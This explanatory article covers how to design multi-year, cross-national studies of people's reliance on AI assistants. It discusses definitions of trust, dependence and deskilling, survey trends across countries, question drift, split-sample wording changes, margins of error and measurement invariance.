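# Designing long-term, cross-national studies of how people rely on AI assistants

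## Reliance, dependence, skill and trust, and the kinds of study that track them

Long-term, cross-national studies of reliance on AI follow what people do with assistants such as ChatGPT, what they think of them, and what they can still do without them, over several years and in more than one country. To show whether people are slowly losing the ability to judge or act without AI, researchers need to measure behaviour, attitude and ability separately. Counts of users are not enough because people also use a tool more when it improves, and polls on trust cannot settle the question because people use plenty of things they distrust. Researchers also do not always mean the same thing by the words they use for these three things.

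Reliance on AI raises worries about people's influence over society as well as their individual skills. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and buying, and because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. They argued that as AI takes over this labour and thought, both sources of influence weaken, and a loss of influence over one system leads to losses in others, as when companies that need few workers spend their money on shaping law and opinion. They call this process gradual disempowerment and think it could become irreversible without any sudden seizure of control by an AI, while growth figures still look healthy.

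A gradual process like that has no single date, so the measurements have to run for years. They also have to cover several countries because the proposed driver is competition, in which those who keep humans involved lose out to those who do not. Data from one country cannot show whether such a drift is general or local.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. In their account, people's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude towards it, which shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this, as when an operator trusts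 a system but has no time to switch it on, or finds that doing so isn't worth the effort. People may also rely on a system they distrust, such as an employee who uses the company chatbot all day because they are given deadlines that presume its use. A survey can therefore find that trust in AI is falling while use is rising, without contradiction.

Safety depends on how well people's trust matches what the machine can do, which Lee and See call calibration. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibration is hard to track in a study that runs over years because the AI changes between rounds. If trust rises by a fifth while the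 AI's error rate halves, people may well be less overtrusting than before. Researchers therefore have to record what the assistants could do each year as well as what people thought of them.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart and act accordingly. Suppose an AI answers 100 factual questions and gets 90 right. Anna accepts every answer and scores 90. Ben accepts 85 of the right answers and two of the wrong ones, and answers the remaining 13 questions himself. If he gets wrong the five that the AI got right, but gets the other eight right, he scores 93. By a simple count of accepted answers, Anna relies on the AI more, at 100 to Ben's 87, but Ben's reliance is more appropriate because he accepts most of the right answers and rejects most of the wrong ones.

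Researchers can compute such figures only if they know which answers were wrong. That makes these studies hard to do, and there are few of them. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what participants did. Nearly all 22 used novices. Raees and Papangelis concluded that trust scores are no guide to appropriate reliance and that the field has not yet agreed on a metric for it.

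Much of what people ask an assistant has no verifiably right answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments as examples. They also distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of handing over things one could do oneself. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone who lets a competent AI write every email for five years may become overdependent without ever accepting a bad draft.

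### When depending on an AI is reasonable

Counting every belief taken from an AI as a loss would be a mistake. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, argues that depending on others for one's beliefs is often rational. A layperson may lack the evidence for a claim, lack the training to gather it, and be unable to follow it when an expert explains it, but can still have good reason to think that the expert has good reason to believe the claim. Anyone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, because there is far more relevant evidence than one person can examine. Asking a second expert about the first only adds another person to depend on.

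Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concluded that a layperson ought not to make up their own mind on matters where there is expert opinion. He allowed exceptions when the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He also held that a chain of authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

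With an AI it is harder to say where the chain ends. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities in their domain, but rejects the view that their output should replace the user's own reasons. He treats the output as one weighty reason among others, and argues that users should normally defer to it except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. Lange worries that AI systems lack the signs people use to tell when a human expert is wrong, such as hesitation or reasoning that an outsider can inspect. Chat assistants do write out reasons on request, which weakens this worry somewhat. But somebody has to check the generated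 explanation too, as Greengrass (2026) points out about AI for doctors in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*.

Hardwig and Lange disagree about how to treat a layperson's objection. Hardwig lets the expert judge the objection, while Lange lets the user withhold belief because of it. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by measuring how often people who overrule an AI turn out to be right. That rate will probably change as the systems improve.

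For a survey or a test, epistemic dependence on AI means relying on an AI for a belief or judgment without being able, or without trying, to check it. Inability and not trying need separate questions, because a lawyer who could verify a citation but doesn't is in a different position from a client who doesn't know how. Over several years, a study should look for people who stop checking and later lose the ability to check. Only a test of ability can detect that loss, since questions about checking habits would miss it.

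### Lost skills, skills never learned, and compulsive use

Skill atrophy, or deskilling, is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, describe it as gradual and partial, so a pass-or-fail test would detect it late. Ibrahim and colleagues see little harm in becoming slower at mental arithmetic when a reliable calculator is available. They see more harm in a broad decline of reasoning, writing and judgment, because people need those abilities to evaluate the AI's answers.

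Atrophy is at least detectable in principle. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, notes that the decline shows up against earlier assessments in which the same person had proved competent. Somebody has to have made those assessments. For a person who learned to write essays with an AI from the start there is no earlier score to fall from, and the risk is what Greengrass, following Berzin and Topol, calls never-skilling: the ability does not form because the AI does the work through which it would have formed. (A third possibility is mis-skilling, in which people absorb the AI's errors as if they were knowledge.)

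A doctor who has forgotten a skill and one who never learned it may both fail an unaided test, so one test may not tell them apart. Greengrass suggests looking at how they respond to a refresher. Memory research has found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so a doctor who lost the skill should improve faster than one who never had it. This prediction would be easy to check by testing people, teaching them briefly and testing them again. School leavers may have begun using AI before anyone tested them, so researchers may have to compare them with earlier cohorts who took the same test at the same age.

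The evidence most often cited for skill atrophy comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025; reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026) compared experienced doctors before and after their centres introduced routine AI assistance. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% after. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, but it might also reflect a change in patients, since the two groups differed in ways that affect detection. Only nineteen doctors took part, and two secondary measures, one of them the detection of advanced growths, showed no significant decline.

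Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, contrasts the colonoscopy result with a study in which radiology residents who had read X-rays with AI made fewer errors. Laurah Turner, a medical educator at the University of Cincinnati, told Cottingham that the two studies are not really comparable and that nobody has yet done a matched comparison. On this evidence, deskilling among doctors is plausible but unproven.

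Compulsive or "problematic" use differs from both reliance and skill. Chalkidis and Søgaard use a standard definition of addiction, which combines repeated failure to control a behaviour with continuing it despite serious harm. A programmer who works with an AI for nine hours a day and doesn't think about it after work meets neither condition. As of 2026, neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the ICD and the DSM, lists AI addiction.

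People's own use of the word "dependent" does not fit any of these definitions neatly. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. Those 74 did not score as dependent on existing scales, many of which borrow from the study of addiction. Participants described using chatbots constantly, wanting to be efficient, handing over tasks and feeling that their own abilities were fading. Milton and colleagues warn against treating ordinary heavy use as an illness. They recruited through an online panel and a newsletter for Microsoft interns, so the one-in-four figure can't be generalized to all young Americans. The result is still a good reason to ask people separately about frequency, delegation, checking and loss of control, rather than whether they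 are "dependent".

### What each kind of study can estimate

Data on all this come in five basic shapes.

| Kind of study | What researchers collect | What it can estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | One sample's answers at one time | How common a behaviour or attitude is, and in which groups | Any change; which of two linked things came first |
| Repeated cross-section | Answers to the same questions from a fresh sample each time | Net change in a population | Which people changed |
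| Panel | Answers or test scores from the same people each time | Change within each person | Why they changed; what happened to those who dropped out |
| Log record | Times, and sometimes contents, of people's sessions with an AI | What people asked and how often, without help from memory | Use of other services; what people did with the answer |
| Experiment | Outcomes for groups that chance has sorted into different conditions | The average effect of a condition on those people over that period | Effects that take years, or that need a whole society |

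Authors often draw conclusions that a study's design can't support. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study by Gerlich, based on interviews and a survey of more than 600 people, as evidence that dependence on AI tools harms critical thinking. A survey at one point in time can show that dependence and weaker critical thinking go together, but not that one causes the other. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more often.

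A panel follows the same people over time, so it can show individual changes that a repeated cross-section, which draws a new sample from the population each time, would miss. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are heavy users of AI at the first wave, or round of data collection, and 300 are heavy users at the second wave a year later. Sampling error aside, a repeated cross-section finds 30% both times, and nothing would seem to have changed. A panel may find that 150 of the original 300 (half) are no longer heavy users and that 150 of the other 700 (about 21%) have become heavy users.

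The two totals do not even narrow the possibilities much. Anything from no turnover to complete turnover fits them:

| Heavy users who left, with as many entering | Heavy users at both waves | Heavy users at one wave or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 150 | 150 | 450 |
| 300 | 0 | 600 |

The number of people at risk depends on which row is true. If a skill fades only in people who remain heavy users from one wave to the next, 300 people are at risk in the first row and nobody in the last. If even a short period of heavy use changes how someone works, the last row is the worst, with 600 people affected. Average test scores can hide individual changes in the same way, when some people improve and as many decline.

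Panels can also show changes in use that never happened. Suppose that nobody's use changes, but at each wave 30 of the 300 heavy users describe themselves as light users and 30 of the 700 light users describe themselves as heavy, with different people making the mistake each time. From one wave to the next, 60 people will appear to leave the heavy group and 60 to join it. Logs avoid this error because they do not rely on self-reports, but in one company's logs, a heavy user who switches to a rival's assistant looks the same as one who stops using AI.

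None of these records shows what AI use causes. To find that out, researchers need a study design that separates the effect of AI from everything else that varies with its use (causal identification), and random assignment is the most dependable way to do this. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial by Wiles and colleagues with almost 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group who were taking on unfamiliar data science tasks. Those with access to AI did the tasks better but did worse on technical questions about the skills involved. That is good evidence about learning in the short run. Skills may take years to atrophy, though, and few people would agree to go without AI for five years to serve as a comparison group. To study slow effects, researchers therefore have to rely mostly on panels that test participants' unaided performance at every wave, or on repeated surveys where no such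 panel exists.

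## Repeated surveys in many countries and the problem of changing questions

Most of what researchers know about attitudes to AI across countries comes from repeated cross-sections. These cost less than panels, and pollsters can run them quickly. Ipsos, for example, questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries within about two weeks in spring 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But a change in the answers reflects a change in people's attitudes only if the question still means what it did last time, and the same countries and the same kinds of people are answering it. In surveys about AI, these conditions fail so often that two large series can show opinion moving in opposite directions over roughly the same years.

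Surveys published in the same week can seem to conflict. In September 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries in which people were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and inequality. Five days later, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism about AI outweighs concern in Gallup's results, also from 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) noted that in 34 of Gallup's countries more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. The two pollsters can both be right, because someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still expect it to put other people out of work.

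Gallup also found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, a pattern it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). A pattern among countries need not hold among the people who live in them, so this finding doesn't show that daily use makes people worry. In May 2026 the University of Ljubljana surveyed Slovenians about generative AI (the kind that produces text or images on request) and found that the most intensive users were less worried than users overall. Among the most intensive users, 19% were concerned about AI's future development and 38% were enthusiastic, compared with 42% and 15% of all users.

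### Falling trust and rising optimism

The most detailed series on trust comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, a little over 1,000 in each. They had asked some of the same questions in 17 of those countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Between the two surveys, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems (an attitude, not a behavior) fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

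Ipsos has run its own survey every year since 2022, and its results look more positive. The share of people who think AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks has gone up each time.

| Share of people who… | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are willing to rely on AI systems (Gillespie and colleagues) | 52% | – | 43% | – |
| see AI systems as trustworthy (Gillespie and colleagues) | 63% | – | 56% | – |
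| think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks (Gillespie and colleagues) | 50% | – | 41% | – |
| feel worried about AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | 49% | – | 62% | – |
| think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| feel nervous about AI products (Ipsos) | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

The two series agree closely on worry, with both showing a rise of 13 points since 2022. The yearly Ipsos surveys also show that the whole rise came between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared, and that nervousness has hardly changed since. Gillespie and colleagues could not have seen this because they had readings from only two years. A straight line through their two figures would suggest that worry will keep climbing by six or seven points a year.

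The real conflict is over benefits, where Gillespie and colleagues' figure falls by nine points and Ipsos' rises by seven. Timing explains part of the gap. Ipsos' figure had risen by only three points up to 2024. The other four points came between its 2024 and 2025 surveys, and it ran the 2025 survey in March and April, after Gillespie and colleagues had finished theirs.

The changing mix of countries does not fully explain the conflict between the two series. Stanford HAI notes that the set of countries in the Ipsos survey has changed over the years, which can move the average even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 28 countries average 54% and the pollster adds two more in which 80% of people agree, the average rises to almost 56% when every country counts equally. But the two series also conflict within several countries that appear in both. Between 2022 and 2025, Ipsos' figure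 for benefits rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. In Gillespie and colleagues' surveys, the average score for benefits against risks fell in all four countries between 2022 and 2024.

The remaining difference between the surveys is the wording of their questions. Gillespie and colleagues asked people how the benefits of AI compare with its risks for them personally, and let them answer that the two balance. Across all 47 countries, 42% chose the benefits, 32% chose the risks and 26% said that they balance. Ipsos asked people whether they agree that there are more benefits than drawbacks. If the 26% had to pick a side and split in the same proportion as everyone else, 57% would choose the benefits (42 out of 74). That is halfway between Ipsos' 55% for 2024 and its 59% for 2025. The two surveys may therefore have found similar levels of optimism, but this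 doesn't explain why their trends go in opposite directions.

A better explanation may be that respondents to the two surveys had different things in mind. Gillespie and colleagues gave each respondent a description of one kind of AI, chosen at random: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI systems in general. Their trend excludes generative AI because they had not asked about it in 2022. The fall they found was therefore in trust in medical AI, hiring software and AI in general, while Ipsos asked about products and services. In the 2024 survey, 52% of people were willing to trust the medical AI and 42% the hiring software. That difference between descriptions is about as large as the fall in willingness to rely on AI over two years.

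People may have become more positive about the AI they choose to use and less positive about the AI that institutions use on them. This would fit both series, but neither tests it. Gillespie and colleagues now have a baseline for generative AI, which 44% of people were willing to trust, so their next survey could test this explanation.

The choice of start and end years can also determine whether a survey shows a rise or a fall. Ipsos' figure for Britain was five points higher in 2025 than in 2022. Ipsos' *The British reserve* compares 2023 with 2026 and shows the same figure falling from 46% to 38%. Both comparisons are correct, but someone who saw only one would have a mistaken idea of where British opinion is heading.

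It also helps to look at averages alongside percentages, because a small shift in opinion can cause a large drop in a percentage. On Gillespie and colleagues' seven-point scale, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0, while the share of people willing to rely on it fell from 52% to 43%. That share counts everyone above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people who move from "somewhat willing" to neutral drop out of it even though their view has barely changed. In Japan, the share halved from 43% to 21% as the average fell from 4.0 to 3.3.

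On this evidence, people are clearly more worried about AI than they were in 2022. Trust in AI has probably fallen too. Perceived trustworthiness fell in 13 of the 17 countries, and the Slovenian researchers also found lower trust in 2026 than in 2025. Different survey questions give different answers about whether people see more benefit in AI than they used to.

None of these trends measures reliance itself, though Gillespie and colleagues asked some questions that come closer. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. More than three quarters of students had felt that they could not complete their work without AI. These are the survey's most useful questions for a long-term study of epistemic dependence, but the researchers did not compare the answers with 2022, so nobody knows whether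 the figures are rising.

Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a set of questions about such behaviour that is asked more often. Every two months, the Global Dialogues project asks people in many countries whether employers expect them to use AI, whether they turn to it for personal advice, and whether AI agents act for them without oversight. It also asks them to rank how far they trust various people and institutions to act in their interest. AI chatbots came second, behind family doctors and ahead of elected representatives and faith leaders. These questions are useful for studying gradual disempowerment, since people who trust a chatbot more than their representatives may come to accept its political judgments without checking them.

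The Global Dialogues samples are too small to track any one country. The survey has questioned about 6,000 people over seven rounds in 70 countries. If they were spread evenly, each round would have about 12 people per country, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. A national figure could go from 40% to 60% between rounds by chance alone. Pooled across countries, a round of about 860 people has a margin of about three points, which is precise enough for a worldwide figure as long as the mix of countries stays the same.

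### Who answers, and who counts as a user

A bigger sample doesn't help if the people in it don't represent the population. Gillespie and colleagues recruited from online research panels and matched their samples to each country's population by age, gender and region, but not by education. University graduates made up 87% of their respondents in India, 82% in Egypt and 78% in Nigeria. The differences they found between countries remained when they controlled for age and education. But only about 130 of the roughly 1,000 Indian respondents had no degree, and all of them had joined an online panel. The survey's finding that 92% of Indians use AI at least every few months therefore describes well-educated Indians who answer surveys online.

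Estimates of use differ widely even in rich countries. In the same survey, 53% of Americans said they used AI tools at least every few months. More than a year later, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put use at 31.3% of working-age Americans and 17.8% of working-age people worldwide. In Slovenia, Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of adults used AI tools around the turn of 2025. The University of Ljubljana, which recruits its panel by random sampling, put the use of generative AI in 2025 at 51% of internet users. "AI tools" is a broader term than "generative AI", so some of that gap is probably real. The rest may come from the kind of people who join online panels, and there is no way to separate the two effects afterwards. Researchers who want to measure a trend should therefore use a single series, and never compare one organisation's figure for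 last year with another's for this year.

Staying within one series doesn't remove another difficulty, which is that the group called "users" keeps changing. In Slovenia generative AI went from 51% of internet users in 2025 to 80% in 2026. If nobody stopped using it, 29 of every 80 users in 2026 were newcomers, or more than a third. People who held out until 2026 probably differ from those who rushed in earlier. Suppose that 60% of the earlier users trust AI and 40% of the newcomers do, and that nobody changes their mind:

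| | Share of internet users | Of these, trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users in 2025 | 51% | 60% |
| Newcomers in 2026 | 29% | 40% |
| All users in 2026 | 80% | 53% |

Average trust among users falls by seven points, and a reporter could truthfully write that users are losing faith in AI, even though no individual user has. A change in who uses AI can shift any other average in the same way. The Slovenian researchers found that people in work and education thought AI saved them less time than a year before. The tools may have disappointed existing users, or the newcomers may have had less to gain.

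Researchers can address this by reporting old and new users separately, as the University of Ljubljana did for trust. Trust fell in both groups, so the arrival of new users can't fully explain the decline. A survey that draws a fresh sample each time can make a similar comparison by asking people when they first used an AI assistant. Researchers can then compare the answers of people who started in, say, 2024 across later waves. People misremember dates, but most can probably say whether they started this year or earlier. Researchers should also publish figures for the whole population, including people who don't use AI, because its membership changes slowly.

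Non-users can answer most questions about attitudes. Gallup interviewed people who knew about AI but had never used it while preparing its AI questions for the 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, and found that many held considered opinions. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that the poll first asks whether people have heard of AI, and those who haven't skip the questions about use and attitudes. This is sensible, because people can't report feelings about something they have never heard of, but it creates another group whose membership changes. If 40% of people in a country have heard of AI this year and 70% have in three years, the later attitude figures will include many people who would have skipped those questions this year.

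### Question drift

Question drift is a change over time in a question's wording or in how people understand the same wording. Researchers can easily spot changes in wording by comparing questionnaires, but to notice changes in meaning, they have to find out what people were thinking when they answered.

Cognitive interviewing is the standard way to test how people understand a survey question. An interviewer puts a draft question to someone, then asks what they took it to mean, what they remembered and how they settled on an answer. In November and December 2025, Gallup ran 48 such interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, or about 12 per country. That is too few to estimate how common a misunderstanding is, but enough to find one.

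When the interviewers asked what AI meant, people generally described chatbots, and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems that businesses use for predictions. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". People surveyed in early 2022 can't have meant that, since ChatGPT did not exist. In late 2022, just before it came out, 54% of employees in the 17 countries told Gillespie and colleagues that they used AI at work, and in China and India 89% did. The 54% and the 67% reported by 2024 therefore refer to largely different sets of tools, and the rise may greatly understate how much people's work changed.

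The standards people use to rate themselves can also change. South Koreans' average rating of their own knowledge of AI fell from 3.1 to 2.7 on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024, while the share of employees using AI at work rose from 51% to 67%. There was probably more to know about AI by 2024, so people rated the same knowledge lower. A survey that asks people to rate their own skill or dependence will face the same problem.

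To settle what "AI" meant, Gallup's interviewers first tried an abstract definition, roughly that AI lets computers do things that usually need human thinking, but it confused more people than it helped. The final questionnaire instead mentions common uses (writing text, making images, audio and video, and answering questions) and names particular tools, chosen to suit each country. This should make the question clear in 2026, but the wording will become outdated because the named tools will change and the listed uses leave out acting on someone's behalf, such as booking a trip or handling a complaint.

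National statistics offices already have this trouble. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), which a group of statisticians and policymakers prepared for the UN's telecommunications agency, compares nine questionnaires on AI use. Six of them show how far the definition of a user varies:

| Questionnaire | Who counts as a user | Tools named |
|---|---|---|
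| Austria, 2025 | Anyone who has ever used AI tools to generate text, images or other content | ChatGPT, DeepL, Microsoft Copilot, Google Bard |
| Brazil, 2025 | Anyone who has used AI tools in the last three months | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, WhatsApp's Meta AI |
| Colombia | Anyone who has used AI tools online in the last 12 months | None, only types such as chatbots and design tools |
| Britain, 2023 | Anyone who has used AI chatbots in the past month | None |
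| Eurostat model questionnaire, 2025 | Anyone who has used generative AI in the last three months to create content | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, LLaMA, Midjourney, DALL-E |
| UN Development Programme, 2025 | Anyone who has used AI tools in the past 12 months | ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot |

Someone who tried ChatGPT once, ten months ago, would count as a user in the Austrian, Colombian and UN Development Programme surveys, but not in those from Brazil, Britain or Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The Austrian questionnaire still listed Google Bard in 2025, although Google had renamed it Gemini in 2024. People who know only the name Gemini might well still answer yes, because the list includes ChatGPT, but each outdated name makes the question a little harder to recognise. The list also includes DeepL, a translation service, so someone who uses AI only for translation would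 probably answer yes in Austria, but might answer no to a question that mentions only chatbots.

Eurostat's wording has a more serious gap for studying reliance. Eurostat asks about using AI to create content such as text, images, programming code or videos. A man who asks a chatbot every evening whether his chest pain is serious and whether he should leave his job could honestly answer no, because he isn't creating content in the ordinary sense. Yet he may depend on AI for his judgment far more than a designer who uses it to make pictures.

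The ITU group considered two ways of making such questions more concrete. Questions about activities, such as translating a text or generating an image, are easy for people to recognise, but statisticians have to update them as new uses appear, and each update can make results harder to compare over time. Questions about areas of life, such as education or work, need updating less often, but people may not connect a particular tool with an area of life without an example, and examples go out of date. The group did not choose between the two and recommended more cognitive interviews first. For studies of reliance, activities seem the better choice, because asking a chatbot to summarise a contract and asking it whether to sign the contract are different kinds of reliance within the same area of life.

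Answer options go out of date too. Gallup's interviewers found that "daily" was too broad to serve as the highest category of use. It put people who use AI once a day together with people who use it many times a day, and the two groups differed strongly in how they used it and how they felt about it. The final questionnaire separates them. Gillespie and colleagues' highest category covers both "most days" and "multiple times a day", and 21% of people were in it. If that share stays at 21% while the people in it go from two questions a day to twenty, their figures will show no change at all. Since heavy users are the likeliest to lose skills, a study needs the most detail at the top of the scale. Splitting the top category is also one of the safer changes to a questionnaire, because researchers can add the new categories back together to compare them with earlier years. (The comparison isn't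 perfect, since some people pick a higher answer when the list goes higher.)

Gallup also dropped a question that asked people whether AI makes them more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants found it interesting but would not choose between the two. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant felt fine about their own prospects but worried about people early in their careers. The final questionnaire has separate yes-or-no questions for feelings such as happy, sad and worried. This is better, but comparing its results with those from an older hopeful-or-worried question will show a change caused by the format.

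The hardest kind of drift to fix comes from AI that people don't notice. The ITU group concluded that household surveys can ask only about AI use that people are aware of. Gillespie and colleagues found that 90% of people used social media, and that 47% didn't know it relies on AI. As companies build assistants into search engines, word processors and phones, more of people's reliance on AI will go unnoticed. Reported use could then level off, or even fall, while people hand over more of their decisions to AI. A survey can narrow the gap by asking about experiences that people notice, such as whether an answer appeared above their search results and whether they clicked through to a source. To measure the rest, researchers need records of what people did on their devices.

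### Asking old and new questions side by side

A long-running survey must thus either keep a question that fewer people understand each year or change the question and lose the trend. For example, when Eurostat rebuilt its index of digital skills in 2021 and added online safety, it had to start a new series because the new figures were not comparable with the old ones.

Researchers can avoid the break by using both versions in the same wave. They split the sample in half at random, put the old question to one half and the new question to the other, and use only the new one from then on. Because chance decides who gets which version, the halves differ only by luck, and any larger gap between their answers comes from the wording. Suppose that a survey of 1,000 people a year makes the change in 2027:

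| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 48% (500 people) | 56% (500 people) |
| 2028 | – | 60% (1,000 people) |

Without the split, the researchers would have compared 48% in 2027 with 60% in 2028 and reported a rise of 12 points. With it, they can see that the new wording raised the 2027 figure from 48% to 56%, so eight of those points come from the wording and use rose by only four.

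Both figures have a margin of error. For the difference between two independent samples, the 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share in each sample and n the number of people. For the change from 56% to 60% this gives

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 500 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) = 0.053,

or 5.3 percentage points. The rise is therefore four points, give or take five, and the researchers can't rule out that nothing changed. The wording effect is eight points, give or take six, so it is very likely real but its size is uncertain. With 2,000 people a year the margin on the rise shrinks to 3.8 points, just enough to tell it from zero, and to bring it down to two points the survey would need about 7,000 people a year. These figures assume simple random samples. Most surveys weight their respondents to match the population, which makes the true margins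 wider, and no formula covers the errors that come from recruiting the wrong people.

About 1,000 people per country, the number Gillespie and colleagues used, is therefore too few to track small yearly changes in a single country when the question wording changes. Pooling 17 countries with 1,000 people each would reduce the margin of error on the average rise to about 1.3 points. Researchers could then say with some confidence that use rose by four points on average, but not in which countries it rose.

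Adding the eight-point gap to every result from before 2027 can badly distort figures from years when use was much lower. Suppose that 10% said yes in 2023. Adding eight points would nearly double the figure to 18%, which assumes that the new wording would have picked up as many extra users when there were few to find. A more cautious method keeps the ratio of the odds constant. In 2027, the odds of a yes were 48 to 52 on the old wording and 56 to 44 on the new one, which is about 1.38 times as high. Applying the same ratio to 2023 turns 10% into about 13%. Neither method can be checked, because nobody asked the new question in 2023, so the adjusted figures deserve less weight the further back they go.

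A single split also can't detect a change in what the words mean. If people increasingly take "AI" to mean chatbots, answers to the old question will drift whether or not a new one exists. Researchers can detect this by continuing to ask part of the sample, perhaps a quarter, the old question in every wave. International school tests such as PISA repeat old questions for much the same reason. If the gap between the two wordings was eight points in 2027 and is two points in 2030, people must have come to understand at least one of them differently. A survey of 1,000 people in one country couldn't detect this six-point change, because the margin of error on the 2030 gap alone is about seven points, but it would show up clearly in data pooled across 17 countries. A few dozen new cognitive interviews could then help researchers find out which question had changed in meaning. They would have to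 run both the interviews and the split in each language, because a revision that makes a question clearer in English may not help in Hindi.

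## Testing whether answers are comparable across countries and years

Even if a question is carefully translated and its wording never changes, the answers may not be comparable. Two people who trust AI equally may answer differently because one of them tends to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. A scale has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group or year. Researchers have standard tests for this, but there is little evidence that scales of trust in AI or dependence on it pass them across countries. The tests also miss shifts that affect all of a scale's questions equally, and a change in what people mean by "dependent" may well be one.

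### How a trait becomes an answer

The tests rest on a simple model of how people answer a question:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer, such as a 4 on a seven-point scale, and η (eta) is the trait that researchers want to measure but can't observe, such as trust in AI. The intercept τ (tau) is the average answer of people whose trait level is zero, which is an arbitrary reference point and doesn't mean a complete lack of trust. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the average answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. Finally, ε (epsilon) is the effect of everything else on the answer, such as a misread word or a bad mood, and it averages zero across people.

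Suppose that people in countries A and B trust AI equally, with an average η of zero, and that the loading λ is 0.8 in both. The intercept τ is 3.0 in A and 3.4 in B, perhaps because people in B agree more readily with any statement. The average answers will then be 3.0 and 3.4. A researcher who assumes equal intercepts will divide the gap of 0.4 by the loading and wrongly conclude that people in B have half a unit more trust. Researchers usually set the unit to one standard deviation of the trait, so this would look like a sizeable difference. Asking more people doesn't help, because averaging removes ε but doesn't change τ.

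From a single question, researchers can't tell whether an average of 3.4 reflects more trust with the same intercept or equal trust with a higher intercept. They need a scale of several questions, or items, so that they can compare patterns of answers across items. Many headline figures about AI come from single questions, so researchers can't test them this way.

### Four tests of increasing strictness

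Researchers usually use multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the model to all groups at once. At each step, they require more of the model's parameters to be equal across groups. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) describe four stages in *Does strict invariance matter?*

| Stage | What researchers hold equal | What they can compare if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Only the structure of the concept |
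| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | How strongly the trait goes with other things, such as AI use |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (τ) | Average levels of the trait, as the model estimates them |
| Strict | Also the spread of the errors (ε) | Plain averages of answers on a rating scale |

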